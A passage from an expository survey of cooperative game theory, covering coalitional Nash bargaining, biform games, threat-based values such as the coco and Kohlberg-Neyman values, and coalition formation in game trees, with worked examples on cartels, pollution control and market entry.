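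In Maschler's own game, where a pair earns 8 and all three players earn 9, the same reasoning gives (4, 4, 1). The two players at lunch would invite the third after all. Player 3 could try to win over player 1 by offering 4.5 of the 8 they could earn together. This is a valid objection under the definition of the core, but Vohra and Ray reject it because players 1 and 3 would split the 8 equally once they had formed a pair, and player 1 would gain nothing. The prediction thus holds only if player 3 cannot make a binding promise to accept less than half, which is a strong restriction in a theory of binding agreements.

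Vohra and Ray prove that, with transferable utility and equal weights, we need to consider only each coalition S's threat to divide its worth v(S) equally, even if some group within S would upset that division. An outcome is therefore unblocked if every coalition S has at least one member who gets v(S)/|S| or more. The core is stricter because it requires the members' average payoff to be at least that much. In the glove game, the core gives player 1 everything, but the coalitional Nash solution gives player 1 half and the other two players a quarter each.

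The weaker requirement leads to an efficiency theorem for games with transferable utility and no externalities. If no partition earns more than the grand coalition, the grand coalition can always find an unblocked division. Players may have different bargaining weights, but each player's weight must be the same in every coalition. With equal weights, the proof uses the pick-and-remove procedure for equal sharing, which yields a partition that no coalition can upset by dividing its worth equally. Since the grand coalition earns at least as much as this partition, it can give every player at least the same payoff.

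Vohra and Ray state the theorem under a condition that is slightly too weak, because it compares the grand coalition only with two separate coalitions at a time. Suppose three players earn 1 each alone, nothing in pairs and 2 all together. The grand coalition passes every such comparison, but it cannot give each player the 1 they could earn alone. The theorem holds if the condition compares the grand coalition with every partition, as the proof requires. The theorem also requires transfers. In a version of the three-player cycle of preferences without transfers, some pair blocks each outcome of the grand coalition.

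The solution can also treat identical players differently when the core would not. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 0.8 together, all three players earn 1, and no other coalition earns anything. Compte and Jehiel's solution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Vohra and Ray's consists of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), because one member with 0.4 is enough to keep the pair from leaving. Players 1 and 2 therefore get 0.7 in total, although they could earn 0.8 without player 3.

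Vohra and Ray connect this result to what they call pragmatic egalitarianism, which means dividing payoffs as equally as possible without driving any coalition away. Bhaskar Dutta and Ray formalised this idea in 1989. They compare two divisions of the same total by adding up what the poorest player gets, then the poorest two, and so on. A division is more equal if none of these sums is smaller and at least one is larger. With transferable utility and equal weights, no unblocked division is more equal than a coalitional Nash solution.

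The solution fits some of the experimental evidence. In the first game of the Osaka experiments, no smaller coalition could give all its members more than 20, so the solution gives each player 25. Grand coalitions whose members could chat usually divided the total this way. A preference for equality explains this result equally well.

### Adding competition between coalitions

With externalities, a coalition's threats depend on what outsiders do. Vohra and Ray therefore adapt coalitional equilibrium, in which each coalition in a partition responds as well as it can to the others. In their version, a coalition chooses the outcome that maximises the weighted product of its members' payoffs, rather than their total, among those that no group within it would block. The result is called a "Nash-in-Nash" equilibrium, a name taken from applied work on firms that bargain in pairs. A partition is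 viable if it has such an equilibrium.

Viability depends on what would happen after a split, so Vohra and Ray work upward from the finest partition, as they did for equilibrium binding agreements. The finest partition, in which every player is alone, is viable if the game has a Nash equilibrium, which they assume. In any coarser partition, a group's threat is what it would get in the partition its departure creates. If that partition is not viable, the group expects one of the coarsest viable partitions that further splits can produce. The predicted outcomes are again the coarsest viable partitions, but the rule for dividing payoffs within each coalition is new.

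Vohra and Ray let the modeller specify a partition whose coalitions are the largest that can form. If each player is alone in this partition, the solutions are the Nash equilibria, so ordinary non-cooperative games are an exact special case of the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the two suspects can form a coalition, both stay silent and get 3 each, because the product of their payoffs is then 9, compared with 0 if only one confesses.

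The cooperative side is less general. With two players, the grand coalition uses Nash's bargaining solution, constrained by the option to leave. With more players and no externalities, the model reproduces neither the core nor the Shapley value, and some of its outcomes lie outside the core. It therefore unites Nash's two theories, but it does not unite non-cooperative games with cooperative theory as a whole.

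### Three countries and a common pollution problem

With externalities, full cooperation may not be viable even when it is efficient and countries can pay each other freely. In Vohra and Ray's example, each of three countries chooses an amount of pollution control zᵢ, from which all three benefit equally. Country i's payoff is

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − zᵢ³/(3aᵢ²),

where aᵢ measures its technology or population size. A larger aᵢ makes control cheaper.

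A country acting alone chooses zᵢ = aᵢ. In a coalition of two, it takes its partner's benefit into account and chooses √2 · aᵢ. In a coalition of three, it chooses √3 · aᵢ. If a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1 and coalition members share equally, the payoffs are as follows.

| Partition | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate countries | 2.67 each | 8 |
| One country alone, two together | 3.50 for the lone country, 2.89 for each of the others | 9.27 |
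| Full cooperation | 3.46 each | 10.39 |

If one country leaves, the other two stay together because they would lose by separating. This is true for any values of the aᵢ. If country 1 leaves, countries 2 and 3 earn 2a₁ + 1.89(a₂ + a₃) together and 2a₁ + 1.67(a₂ + a₃) in total if they separate. Country 1 can therefore count on their continued cooperation and gets

(2/3)a₁ + √2(a₂ + a₃).

Countries 2 and 3 have similar threats. The three threats add up to (2/3 + 2√2)(a₁ + a₂ + a₃), or 3.495 times the sum of the technology parameters. Full cooperation yields only 2√3, or 3.464, times that sum, so no division can satisfy all three countries. The coarsest viable partitions therefore consist of a pair and a free-rider.

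The conclusion holds for any inequality between the countries and any bargaining weights, but only by a small margin. If leaving reduced what each country could get on its own by 1%, full cooperation would be viable. By comparison, three equal countries lose about 11% of their total payoff by failing to cooperate.

Inequality between countries affects how a pair shares its gains. If country 1 has left, country 2 could also break off and benefit from what country 3 does alone. When a₃ is more than about 4.8 times a₂, breaking off is worth more to country 2 than half of the pair's total. Country 2, which has the smaller aᵢ, then gets the larger share.

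### Identical firms with unequal shares

The most serious threat can also come from a pair. Vohra and Ray model three identical firms racing for a patent worth 1, where firms that do research together become more productive. Suppose the firms are very patient and a pair can do research at a given speed for a sixteenth of one firm's cost. A pair racing against the third firm then earns 0.72 after costs, or 0.36 per member, and the third firm earns 0.12. If all three work together, they have no rival, so they can work slowly and keep almost the entire prize.

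If the firms divided the total equally, each would get about 0.33, and any two would leave together. But the grand coalition survives if at least two firms get 0.36, because every pair then includes a firm that would not gain by leaving. The solution gives two firms 0.36 and the third about 0.28, although the firms are identical. Outsiders lose when others combine in this example, whereas they gain in the pollution example.

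### Cartels with unequal costs

In the market with three identical firms, if one firm leaves the cartel, the other two split up as well, so the full cartel is stable. Cost differences can change this by making pairs viable, because a pair can produce all its output at the cheaper firm and pay the other to stay idle.

Suppose the price is A minus total output, and firm i has a constant unit cost cᵢ. If a partition has k coalitions and C is the sum of each coalition's lowest cost, a coalition whose lowest cost is c earns

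((A + C)/(k + 1) − c)².

Vohra and Ray compare two markets. The first has A = 10 and costs of 2, 3 and 4. The second has A = 23 and costs of 1, 3 and 5.

| Partition | Profits in the first market | Profits in the second market |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 7.56, 3.06, 0.56 | 49, 25, 9 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 9, 4 | 64, 36 |
| {2}, {1,3} | 4, 9 | 36, 64 |
| {3}, {1,2} | 1.78, 11.11 | 21.78, 75.11 |
| {1,2,3} | 16 | 121 |

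In both markets, every pair earns more than its members would earn separately, so all the pairs are viable. A firm that leaves the full cartel can therefore expect the other two to stay together.

In the first market, firms 1, 2 and 3 need at least 9, 4 and 1.78 to stay in the full cartel, a total of 14.78. The cartel earns 16, so it is viable. With equal weights, the solution is as close to equal division as these minimums allow. Firm 1 gets its minimum of 9, which leaves 7 for the other two. An equal split would give firm 2 only 3.5, so it gets its minimum of 4 and firm 3 gets the remaining 3.

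These shares assume that each firm earns zero if talks fail, which is the profit of a firm that produces nothing. It is not obvious why the firms would stop producing in that case. If all three instead competed separately, they would earn 7.56, 3.06 and 0.56. Adding an equal share of the remaining 4.81 to each profit would give about (9.17, 4.67, 2.17).

In the second market, the firms need 64, 36 and 21.78, which add up to 121.78. The full cartel earns 121, so it is not viable. The firms end up in one of the three partitions with a pair, earning at most 100 in total.

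Costs differ more in the second market, where the full cartel fails, but they differ less relative to the size of the market. The gap between neighbouring firms' costs is 12.5% of A − c₁ in the first market and 9.1% in the second. With equally spaced costs, as in both examples, the profit formula implies that the full cartel fails only when this gap is between about 7.7% and 9.3%. Below this range, at least one pair would break up after the third firm left, which makes leaving less attractive. Above it, every pair would stay together, but the firms with higher costs earn so little alone that the full cartel can satisfy every firm.

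In Vohra and Ray's examples, as in equilibrium binding agreements, full cooperation is at risk when a smaller coalition would survive a departure.

### Restrictions on leaving and regrouping

As with equilibrium binding agreements, a group that leaves its coalition cannot recruit outsiders, and separate coalitions cannot merge. In the second market, firms that have split into {1} and {2,3} earn 100. They could all gain by forming the full cartel and sharing the extra 21, but this merger is not allowed in the model. In contrast, when firms can renegotiate in the dynamic process, no stationary equilibrium is permanently inefficient in markets like this one.

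In supplementary notes, Vohra and Ray explain why allowing leavers to join outsiders is difficult. Suppose a member of one coalition considers joining a member of another. The first coalition needs to worry about this only if the second has not given its own member enough to stay. Each coalition's safe choices then depend on how the other divides its payoffs. The recursion also fails, for the same reason as in the earlier model.

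The notes suggest two repairs. One is to look for mutually consistent threats, meaning that if everyone expects these threats, the resulting bargains produce the same threats. The other is to limit how often any coalition can form, so that the process must end and we can work backwards. Vohra and Ray do not develop either repair, nor do they show that consistent threats exist.

Choosing the coarsest viable partition is also an assumption. Vohra and Ray imagine that negotiations begin with everyone in one coalition and break down as little as possible. If the players began separately, they might stop at a finer partition. Even complete separation is always viable, since viability tests only whether coalitions would split, and a single player cannot split. The rule can also select more than one partition. In the pollution example it selects three, so it does not determine which country free-rides.

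## Strategic moves that set up or threaten a cooperative game

In Vohra and Ray's model, the members of a coalition settle their actions and shares in a single bargain. Two older approaches treat actions differently. In a biform game, players first act separately and then bargain over what their actions made possible. In the theory of the value of a strategic game, players bargain over everything, and what they could do separately matters only as a threat.

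### Moves that shape a market

*Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2004; journal version 2007) models business strategy as moves that firms make to improve their later bargaining position. Each player i first chooses a strategy sᵢ. Each combination of strategies s determines a characteristic function V(s), which gives the worth of every coalition. The players then bargain freely, and the core of V(s) limits what each can get.

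Suppose two firms can each make two units of a product at no cost per unit, and three buyers want one unit each. A unit is worth 4 to a buyer, or 7 if its maker has spent 5 on improving it. The core gives the following results:

- If neither firm innovates, four units compete for three buyers. The price falls to zero, and each buyer gains 4.
- If only firm 1 innovates, firm 2's units still sell for nothing. Three buyers compete for firm 1's two better units, which sell for the extra 3 they are worth. Firm 1 takes in 6 and keeps 1 after its investment.
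- If both innovate, four better units compete for three buyers. The price is again zero, and each firm loses its 5.

These payoffs define an ordinary strategic game between the firms.

| | Firm 2 keeps the old product | Firm 2 innovates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 keeps the old product** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Firm 1 innovates** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, exactly one firm innovates. In a third, each firm innovates with probability 1/6, so both lose 5 with probability 1/36.

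### From a range of payoffs to a single number

The core often allows a range of payoffs for each player. In another of Brandenburger and Stuart's examples, a supplier can make one unit of an input at a cost of 1. Buyers would pay 9 for firm 1's finished product and 3 for firm 2's. For an additional cost of 1, the supplier can put its logo on the products, which raises what buyers would pay for firm 2's product to 7 but doesn't change what they would pay for firm 1's.

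| | Supplier gets | Firm 1 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logo | 2 to 8 | 0 to 6 | 8 |
| Logo | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 | 7 |

Firm 1 always gets the input, but it has to outbid firm 2, which would pay up to 3 without the logo and up to 7 with it. Everything above that bid is open to negotiation.

To compare the two situations, the supplier needs to know how well it will negotiate. Each player therefore has a confidence index αᵢ between 0 and 1, and values a cooperative game at

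αᵢ · (the most i can get in the core) + (1 − αᵢ) · (the least i can get in the core).

The supplier prefers the logo if 7α + 5(1 − α) > 8α + 2(1 − α), which means α < 3/4. So unless it is very confident, it wastes 1 on strengthening a firm it will not supply.

Low confidence can also prevent a useful investment. If an upstream firm spends 4, it and a downstream firm can together earn 7. In the core, the upstream firm's payoff after subtracting its investment ranges from −4 to 3, so it invests only if its confidence index exceeds 4/7.

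The indices are subjective and may conflict. If both firms have an index of 0.6, the upstream firm expects 0.2 and the downstream firm 4.2, although only 3 is available after the investment. Brandenburger and Stuart see no logical difficulty in such a disagreement, since a Nash equilibrium requires only that players predict each other's strategies correctly. But at least one firm will get less than it expected, so the indices that explain the firms' moves can't also correctly predict both payoffs.

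The index also does not reflect the shape of the core. In *Generalized Biform Games*, Cappelli and Chatain (2021) consider makers of hardware, an operating system and application software, who can earn 3 together and nothing otherwise. Each can get anything from 0 to 3 in the core. If a second, identical hardware maker enters, competition leaves both hardware makers with nothing. The other two now split the 3 between themselves, but the range for each is still 0 to 3, so a player with a fixed index sees no benefit. Cappelli and Chatain add the average payoff over the core to the formula, which reduces to the original when the average has no weight. For each of the other two, this average rises from 1 to 1.5 when the second hardware maker enters, which explains why companies encourage competition among the makers of complementary products.

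### When separate moves are efficient

Brandenburger and Stuart give three conditions that together rule out waste like the supplier's logo. They use a player's added value, the amount by which the grand coalition's worth would fall without that player.

1. After any combination of strategies, the added values sum to the grand coalition's worth.
2. A player's strategy does not affect what the others could earn without that player.
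3. Whether one player's change of strategy raises the total does not depend on the others' strategies.

No player can get more than their added value in the core, because the others would otherwise do better without them. When the added values sum to the total, everyone must get their full added value. By the second condition, a player who changes strategy then gains exactly as much as the total does. The total therefore works like the potential in symmetric hedonic games, and at an equilibrium no player can raise it by changing strategy alone. The third condition ensures that no combination of changes can raise it either.

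The logo example violates the first condition. Without the logo, the supplier's added value is 8 and firm 1's is 6, which sum to more than the total value of 8. Negative advertising can violate the second. Suppose three firms have one unit each to sell to two buyers, who value every unit at 2. If firm 1 runs advertisements that reduce the value of its rivals' units to 1, it earns 1 instead of nothing, while the total falls from 4 to 3. A choice between technical standards can violate the third. Three firms get 2 each with an old standard and 3 each with a new one, but a firm that switches alone gets 1, so they may all stay with the old one.

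The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The innovation game fails the first and third, yet the total is 13 when exactly one firm innovates, 12 when neither does, and 11 when both do.

### When the core is empty

If the core of some V(s) is empty, there is no range to which the confidence index can apply. Dividing the game differently between the stages sometimes solves this problem. Suppose the two firms sell only the old product, and each must pay a small fixed cost ε to operate. If paying ε is part of the cooperative game, either firm could serve any two buyers and earn 8 − ε with them. Because of these options, every buyer must get at least 4, or 12 in total, but only 12 − 2ε is available after the fixed costs, so the core is empty.

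Brandenburger and Stuart instead have each firm decide in the first stage whether to pay ε. If only one firm pays, three buyers compete for its two units, and that firm earns 8 − ε. If both pay, the price is zero and each firm loses ε. Every resulting cooperative game has a nonempty core, and the instability becomes a contest over which firm will operate. Brandenburger and Stuart say they have no answer for empty cores in general.

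Cappelli and Chatain suggest replacing the core with a weaker requirement. In their example, three players earn 10 together, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 7, 8 and 6. The players' added values are 4, 2 and 3, which leaves 1 to divide equally, so they expect 4⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓. These expected payoffs can be used in the first stage, but every pair could earn more by leaving. Players 1 and 2, for instance, expect 6⅔ together and could earn 7 on their own. The method thus assumes that the grand coalition forms in the kind of game where this is most doubtful.

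### Which games and partitions the biform model covers

Cooperative and non-cooperative games are both special cases of the biform model. If every player has only one strategy, a single characteristic function remains, and the analysis starts from its core. If no coalition ever earns more than its members earn separately, the core contains only those separate earnings. The equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of an ordinary strategic game, whatever the players' confidence indices.

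However, players in a biform game never agree on their first-stage strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both suspects confess unless the modeller moves their choice to the second stage, where they can sign a contract.

Brandenburger and Stuart need no expectation rule because they specify V(s) directly for every combination of strategies. This handles moves made before the bargaining, but V(s) is still a characteristic function, so it assigns each coalition a single worth regardless of how its rivals are grouped. In the three-firm cartel, firms that choose their outputs separately in the first stage cannot collude on them. If they choose outputs in the second stage, a coalition's worth again depends on how its rivals are grouped.

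The model can still predict a partition into trading groups. When only firm 1 innovates, firm 1 and two buyers earn 9, and firm 2 and the third buyer earn 4. Their total of 13 equals what all five players earn together, so by Aumann and Dreze's result on the superadditive cover, the core payoffs are also stable for this partition. The model predicts that the innovator will serve two customers and its rival one, but it does not determine which firm innovates or which buyers it serves. In the logo example, it predicts that the supplier, firm 1 and one buyer trade while everyone else is left out. Such a prediction is possible only if separate groups can earn as much as the grand coalition.

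In *The Allocation of Interests and The Maximization of Each Player's Benenfits*, Xiang, Luo and Yang (2025) propose a way to turn any strategic game into a biform game. The players share the gains from cooperation by an allocation rule that they treat as a convention, and each still pursues their own interest. The paper's examples include a Chinese proverb in which one monk fetches two buckets of water, two monks share one load, and three have no water. Xiang, Luo and Yang conclude that equal division encourages cooperation but weakens incentives and may lead people to opt out, while division by contribution rewards effort but ends with the players not cooperating.

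They also find, for food-safety inspections, that people who share the benefits equally must share the costs equally too. The three-player public good game shows why. A contributor who bears the whole cost of 1 loses 0.4, but gains 0.6 − ⅓, or about 0.27, if all three share the cost. However, the three must accept this rule before anyone contributes, and each would still rather free-ride.

### Putting a price on threats

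The value of a strategic game is an estimate, made before play, of what each player's position is worth if everyone can make binding agreements and side payments. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, trace it to Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi.

Nash's version for two players has two steps. Each player first declares a threat to carry out if talks fail. The players then choose the actions with the highest total payoff, s, and split the gain over the threat outcome equally. If the threats would give them π₁ and π₂, player 1 gets

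π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂),

and player 2 gets ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). Only the difference π₁ − π₂ matters. Player 1 wants it to be as large as possible and player 2 as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, there is a number δ such that player 1 can guarantee a difference of at least δ and player 2 can hold it to at most δ.

Consider this game:

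| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 0 | 3, 1 |

Player 2 always does better with right, and player 1's best reply is bottom, so the only Nash equilibrium gives payoffs (3, 1). The highest total is 8, at top left. Player 1's payoff minus player 2's is 4 or −2 in the top row, and 4 or 2 in the bottom row. Player 1 can guarantee a difference of at least 2 by playing bottom, and player 2 can prevent a larger one by playing right. So δ = 2, and the value is (4 + 1, 4 − 1) = (5, 3). The players choose top left, and player 1 makes a side payment of 1 to player 2.

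Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same result by splitting the game into a common part and a competitive part. They call their solution the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. For each pair of payoffs (a, b), both players get (a + b)/2 in the common part, while in the competitive part player 1 gets (a − b)/2 and player 2 loses the same amount. The top-left pair, (6, 2), for example, splits into (4, 4) and (2, −2). The best common payoff is 4, and the competitive game is worth 1 to player 1, which again gives (5, 3). They also show that the major solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, coincide for two players with transferable utility and complete information.

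In this game, the best threats happen to be the equilibrium strategies. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, they are not.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 would never choose bottom in a Nash equilibrium, where the payoffs are (1, 5). But as a threat, bottom reduces the difference between the players' payoffs to zero, so the value is (3, 3), and player 2 transfers 2 to player 1.

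Shapley's original approach first finds what each player can guarantee, here 1 and 0, and then applies the Shapley value, which gives (3.5, 2.5). Harsanyi objected that this ignores the harm a threat does to the player who makes it. Suppose player 1 gets −1 instead of 0 at bottom left. The guaranteed amounts do not change, so the Shapley value stays the same. But δ falls to −1, and the value computed from δ becomes (2.5, 3.5).

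### Threats between coalitions

The split into common and competitive parts extends easily to more players. But as Kalai and Kalai pointed out in an earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), zero-sum games with three or more players have no simple minmax value. Harsanyi's solution was to let each coalition S face all the outsiders as if they were a single opponent. The threat power δ(S) is the largest difference that S can guarantee between its own total payoff and the outsiders' total. For the grand coalition, it is simply the highest total available. Player i's value is then

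(1/n) · (the sum, over k = 1, …, n, of the average δ(S) over all coalitions S with k members that include i).

In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, three players always receive equal payoffs. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 3 has no choice. Each player gets 2 at top left, 1 at bottom right and 0 otherwise.

| Coalition size | Threat powers of coalitions with player 1 | Average |
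|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}: −2/3 | −2/3 |
| 2 | {1,2}: 2, {1,3}: 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | {1,2,3}: 6 | 6 |

Player 1's value is (−2/3 + 4/3 + 6)/3, or 2 2/9. Player 2 gets the same, and player 3 gets 1 5/9. Although all three want the same outcome, player 3 has to give the others 2/9 each not to sabotage it.

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that only this formula satisfies five conditions. Four adapt Shapley's conditions to strategic games, and one of these requires the players to share the highest possible total. Under the fifth, everyone gets zero if every coalition's threat power is zero. The proof uses their earlier *Games of Threats* (2017), which extended Shapley's conditions to functions in which a coalition's threat power is always the negative of the outsiders'.

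The value uses only the difference between the coalition's total and the outsiders' total, and the minmax theorem guarantees that this difference is unique. Xiang and colleagues object that Harsanyi's threats are often not unique, which leaves a coalition's worth undefined. This is a problem if we want the two totals separately.

Kohlberg and Neyman also use the formula to estimate how much a corrupt official could extract. An official who can approve or reject each project separately gets half the projects' total worth. An official who must approve or reject a large number of equally valuable projects together gets only a quarter, because a rejection also hurts the official's own allies. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% between them, but if either can approve alone, they get only about 8%.

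Information can also be valuable. Suppose firm 1 earns 4 if it chooses the same technology as firm 2 and the market favours that technology, which happens half the time. Otherwise, neither firm earns anything. The value is (1.5, 0.5), because firm 2 can cut firm 1's expected profit from 2 to 1 by choosing at random. A third firm that makes no choices but knows which technology the market will favour raises the total expected profit from 2 to 4, and the value becomes (2, 1, 1).

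### Full cooperation as an assumption

The value always divides the grand coalition's total, so it does not predict how players will split into coalitions. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that they assume this efficiency. Ray and Vohra, in their model of binding agreements, and Maskin reject that assumption.

For a Cournot cartel, the value depends only on what each firm would earn as a monopolist. In Vohra and Ray's second market, with unit costs of 1, 3 and 5, these profits are 121, 100 and 81. All three firms share the first 81 equally, the two most efficient firms split the next 19, and firm 1, the most efficient, keeps the last 21. The value is therefore (57.5, 36.5, 27). The cartel would not hold together under this division, because firm 1 can count on 64 if it leaves.

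The value guarantees a player only as much as they could secure alone against hostile opponents. In this market and in the public good game, that amount is zero, far less than a player can expect to get by leaving.

### The incentive to invent threats

Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value rewards players for finding new ways to hurt each other. If a player acquires an option that costs them nothing and that their opponent would pay 1,000 to avoid, the player can demand 500 for not using it.

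Diffractor blames the condition that an extra action never makes a player worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because the opponent has to swerve, so giving that driver a steering wheel weakens their position.

Diffractor tentatively proposes an alternative in which players fall back on a correlated equilibrium, where no player gains by deviating from the action a shared random signal assigns them, and then split the gains equally. The game with the value (5, 3) keeps that value. In the game where player 1 threatens to reduce both payoffs to zero, the only correlated equilibrium gives payoffs of (1, 5), which already have the highest total, so player 2 no longer pays anything.

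But many games have several correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. With more than two players, we must also decide whether outsiders would act together or separately when a coalition falls back on its equilibrium. The proposal therefore needs an expectation rule, which Harsanyi's method avoids by assuming that all outsiders unite against the coalition.

### How much does the construction unify?

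*Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts by Diffractor on the Alignment Forum, describes the coco value, the Shapley value and Nash's bargaining solution as "all equivalent". More precisely, each is a special case of a solution that Harsanyi published in 1963.

Harsanyi's solution also covers games without transferable utility. It assigns each player's utility an exchange rate and calculates the value as if players could pay each other at those rates. The rates are right if the players can achieve the resulting payoffs without paying each other. With three or more players, every smaller coalition must use the same rates to divide what it would get in a conflict with the outsiders.

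For example, suppose two players can agree on payoffs of (4, 0), payoffs of (0, 2), or a lottery between them, and get nothing if they disagree. If we count player 2's utility double, the expected payoffs total 4 whatever they agree on, and each player should get 2. In the original units this is (2, 1), which a fair coin toss achieves. It is also Nash's bargaining solution, since it maximises the product of the payoffs.

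With transferable utility, the solution reduces to Kohlberg and Neyman's value, which for two players is the coco value. If outsiders also cannot affect a coalition's total payoff, the solution is the Shapley value. So the three solutions agree where their domains overlap, if we derive the Shapley value from threat powers. If we derive it from what coalitions can guarantee, it can differ from the coco value, as (3.5, 2.5) differs from (3, 3). Kohlberg and Neyman prove that the two versions of the Shapley value agree in constant-sum games and in economies where people only trade their possessions.

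Harsanyi's extension of the Shapley value is also not the only one. Kalai describes an egalitarian value that equals the Shapley value when utility is transferable, but equalises the players' gains in two-person bargaining. In the lottery example, it gives each player 4/3 instead of (2, 1). The construction also doesn't cover the core or the nucleolus. In the glove game, both give everything to the owner of the left glove, who gets only 2/3 under the Shapley value.

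The construction also does not contain Nash equilibrium as a special case. The two give the same result in two-player constant-sum games, where the players have nothing to gain by cooperating, but the game with the value (5, 3) has only one equilibrium, with payoffs (3, 1).

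## Game trees in which players can merge into coalitions

John von Neumann observed in 1928 that any two players in a three-person game may gain by acting together, and that a satisfactory general theory of such cooperation was still missing. *The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (Ismail 2018, revised 2023) proposes such a theory. It starts from an ordinary non-cooperative game tree and lets players merge into coalitions during play, whereas Kohlberg and Neyman assume that everyone cooperates and ask what threats are worth.

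The main illustration is a market-entry game. Firm 1 can enter a small country, where firm 2 leads the market and firm 3 follows, or a large country, where firm 4 has a monopoly. The firms already there can fight or accommodate the newcomer. Firm 3 chooses only if firm 2 fights.

| Market that firm 1 enters | Response | Payoffs of firms 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Firm 2 accommodates | 30, 40, 30, 0 |
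| Small | Firm 2 fights, firm 3 accommodates | 10, 30, 60, 0 |
| Small | Firms 2 and 3 both fight | 0, 60, 40, 0 |
| Large | Firm 4 accommodates | 25, 0, 0, 95 |
| Large | Firm 4 fights | 20, 0, 0, 100 |

If the firms act independently, we solve the game by backward induction, which starts with the last decisions and works towards the first. Firm 3 would accommodate, because 60 is more than 40. Firm 2 would therefore get 30 by fighting and 40 by accommodating, so it accommodates. In the large market, firm 4 would fight. Firm 1 would get 30 in the small market and 20 in the large one, so it enters the small market, and the payoffs are (30, 40, 30, 0). This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the players would also respond as well as they can at points that play never reaches.

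But if firms 2 and 3 agreed to fight, they would get 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 30.

### Solving a tree with mergers

Ismail adds to the game tree a list of feasible coalitions and a utility function for each. If play ends at z and the partition is π, coalition C has utility u_C(z | π), which its members choose their actions to maximize. Each member i also keeps an individual utility uᵢ(z | π), which determines whether i is willing to join. Because both utilities depend on π, they can include externalities and the costs of forming a coalition. In the market-entry game, mergers cost nothing and a coalition's utility is the sum of its members' payoffs.

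To find out whether a merger would take place, Ismail compares the game with its parallel games. A parallel game is a copy in which the player about to move has already merged with one or more players who move later, and the merged players act as one. At each decision, once we have solved everything that follows, the procedure is this:

1. Find the best move for the player about to act, i, if i stays alone. Later players may still form coalitions. The result is the first benchmark.
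2. Solve the parallel game for every feasible coalition that i could form.
3. Arrange these solutions from worst to best for i.
4. Go up the list. If every member of i's coalition strictly prefers a solution to the current benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark.
5. The last benchmark is the prediction for this point in the tree.

A cooperative equilibrium system is a complete set of predictions about actions and coalitions for every part of the tree and every parallel game. A deviation from it would have to be credible, meaning that the players who deviate end up better off than if they had not, after everyone else has reacted. Nash equilibrium instead holds the other players' strategies fixed.

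In the market-entry game, firm 2 would accommodate if it acted alone. If it merges with firm 3, the pair can earn 100 if both fight, compared with 70 if firm 2 accommodates and 90 if only firm 2 fights. Both firms gain from merging, so they would merge. Firm 1 foresees that it would get nothing in the small market, so it enters the large one if it stays alone. The first benchmark for firm 1's decision is therefore (20, 0, 0, 100).

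Suppose that firm 1 merges with firm 2. Their best plan is to enter the small market and accommodate, which gives them 30 and 40 instead of 20 and 0. Both agree, and the payoffs return to (30, 40, 30, 0). No other coalition can give firm 1 more, because 30 is its highest payoff anywhere in the tree. The outcome is the same as under independent play, but it now depends on a contract between firms 1 and 2.

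The contract has to be binding because, once firm 1 has entered the small market, firm 2 could get 60 instead of 40 by leaving firm 1 and joining firm 3. Ismail describes members as free to leave and calls a contract binding if breaking it costs more than keeping it. But the example includes no such cost, and merged players can never separate under the procedure.

### Threats that depend on other coalitions

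A coalition can affect the outcome even if it never forms. Suppose accommodation in the large market leads to (60, 0, 0, 70) instead of (25, 0, 0, 95). Firm 4 would still rather fight and get 100, so it has no reason to help firm 1 if firm 1 would otherwise enter the large market alone. But firms 1 and 2 would both gain by merging, which would leave firm 4 with nothing. To avoid this, firm 4 agrees to merge with firm 1 and accommodate, and the payoffs are (60, 0, 0, 70).

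Ismail then lets firm 2 start with 100 in cash. Firm 2 can now persuade firm 1 to enter the small market after all by paying it 31. Firm 1 ends with 61 instead of 60, and firm 2 gains 40 − 31 = 9. This works because firm 4 has no cash in the example. If it did, it could outbid firm 2, since firm 4 stands to lose 70 and firm 2 to gain only 40.

Another of Ismail's variations is less convincing. It restores the original payoffs, except that firm 2 gets 50 instead of 0 when firm 1 enters the large market and firm 4 fights. Independent play still leads to (30, 40, 30, 0). Firm 2 now refuses to merge with firm 1, because it would get 40 instead of 50, and Ismail concludes that the outcome is (20, 50, 0, 100).

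This overlooks a merger between firms 1 and 3, which the definitions allow. If firm 3 has committed to firm 1, it will not join firm 2 in a fight. If firm 2 fought anyway, firms 1 and 3 would accommodate, because that earns them 70 together and fighting earns them only 40, and firm 2 would get 30. Firm 2 therefore accommodates to get 40, and the payoffs are again (30, 40, 30, 0), with firm 3 as the partner. Firm 1 gets 30 instead of 20, and firm 3 gets 30 instead of 0. Ismail's result holds only if firms 1 and 3 cannot merge, although the example assumes that every coalition is feasible.

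### Existence and computation

Ismail proves that every finite game of this kind has a cooperative equilibrium system. If players observe all earlier moves, the procedure finds one in which nobody randomises. Players may have to randomise if some moves are hidden or simultaneous.

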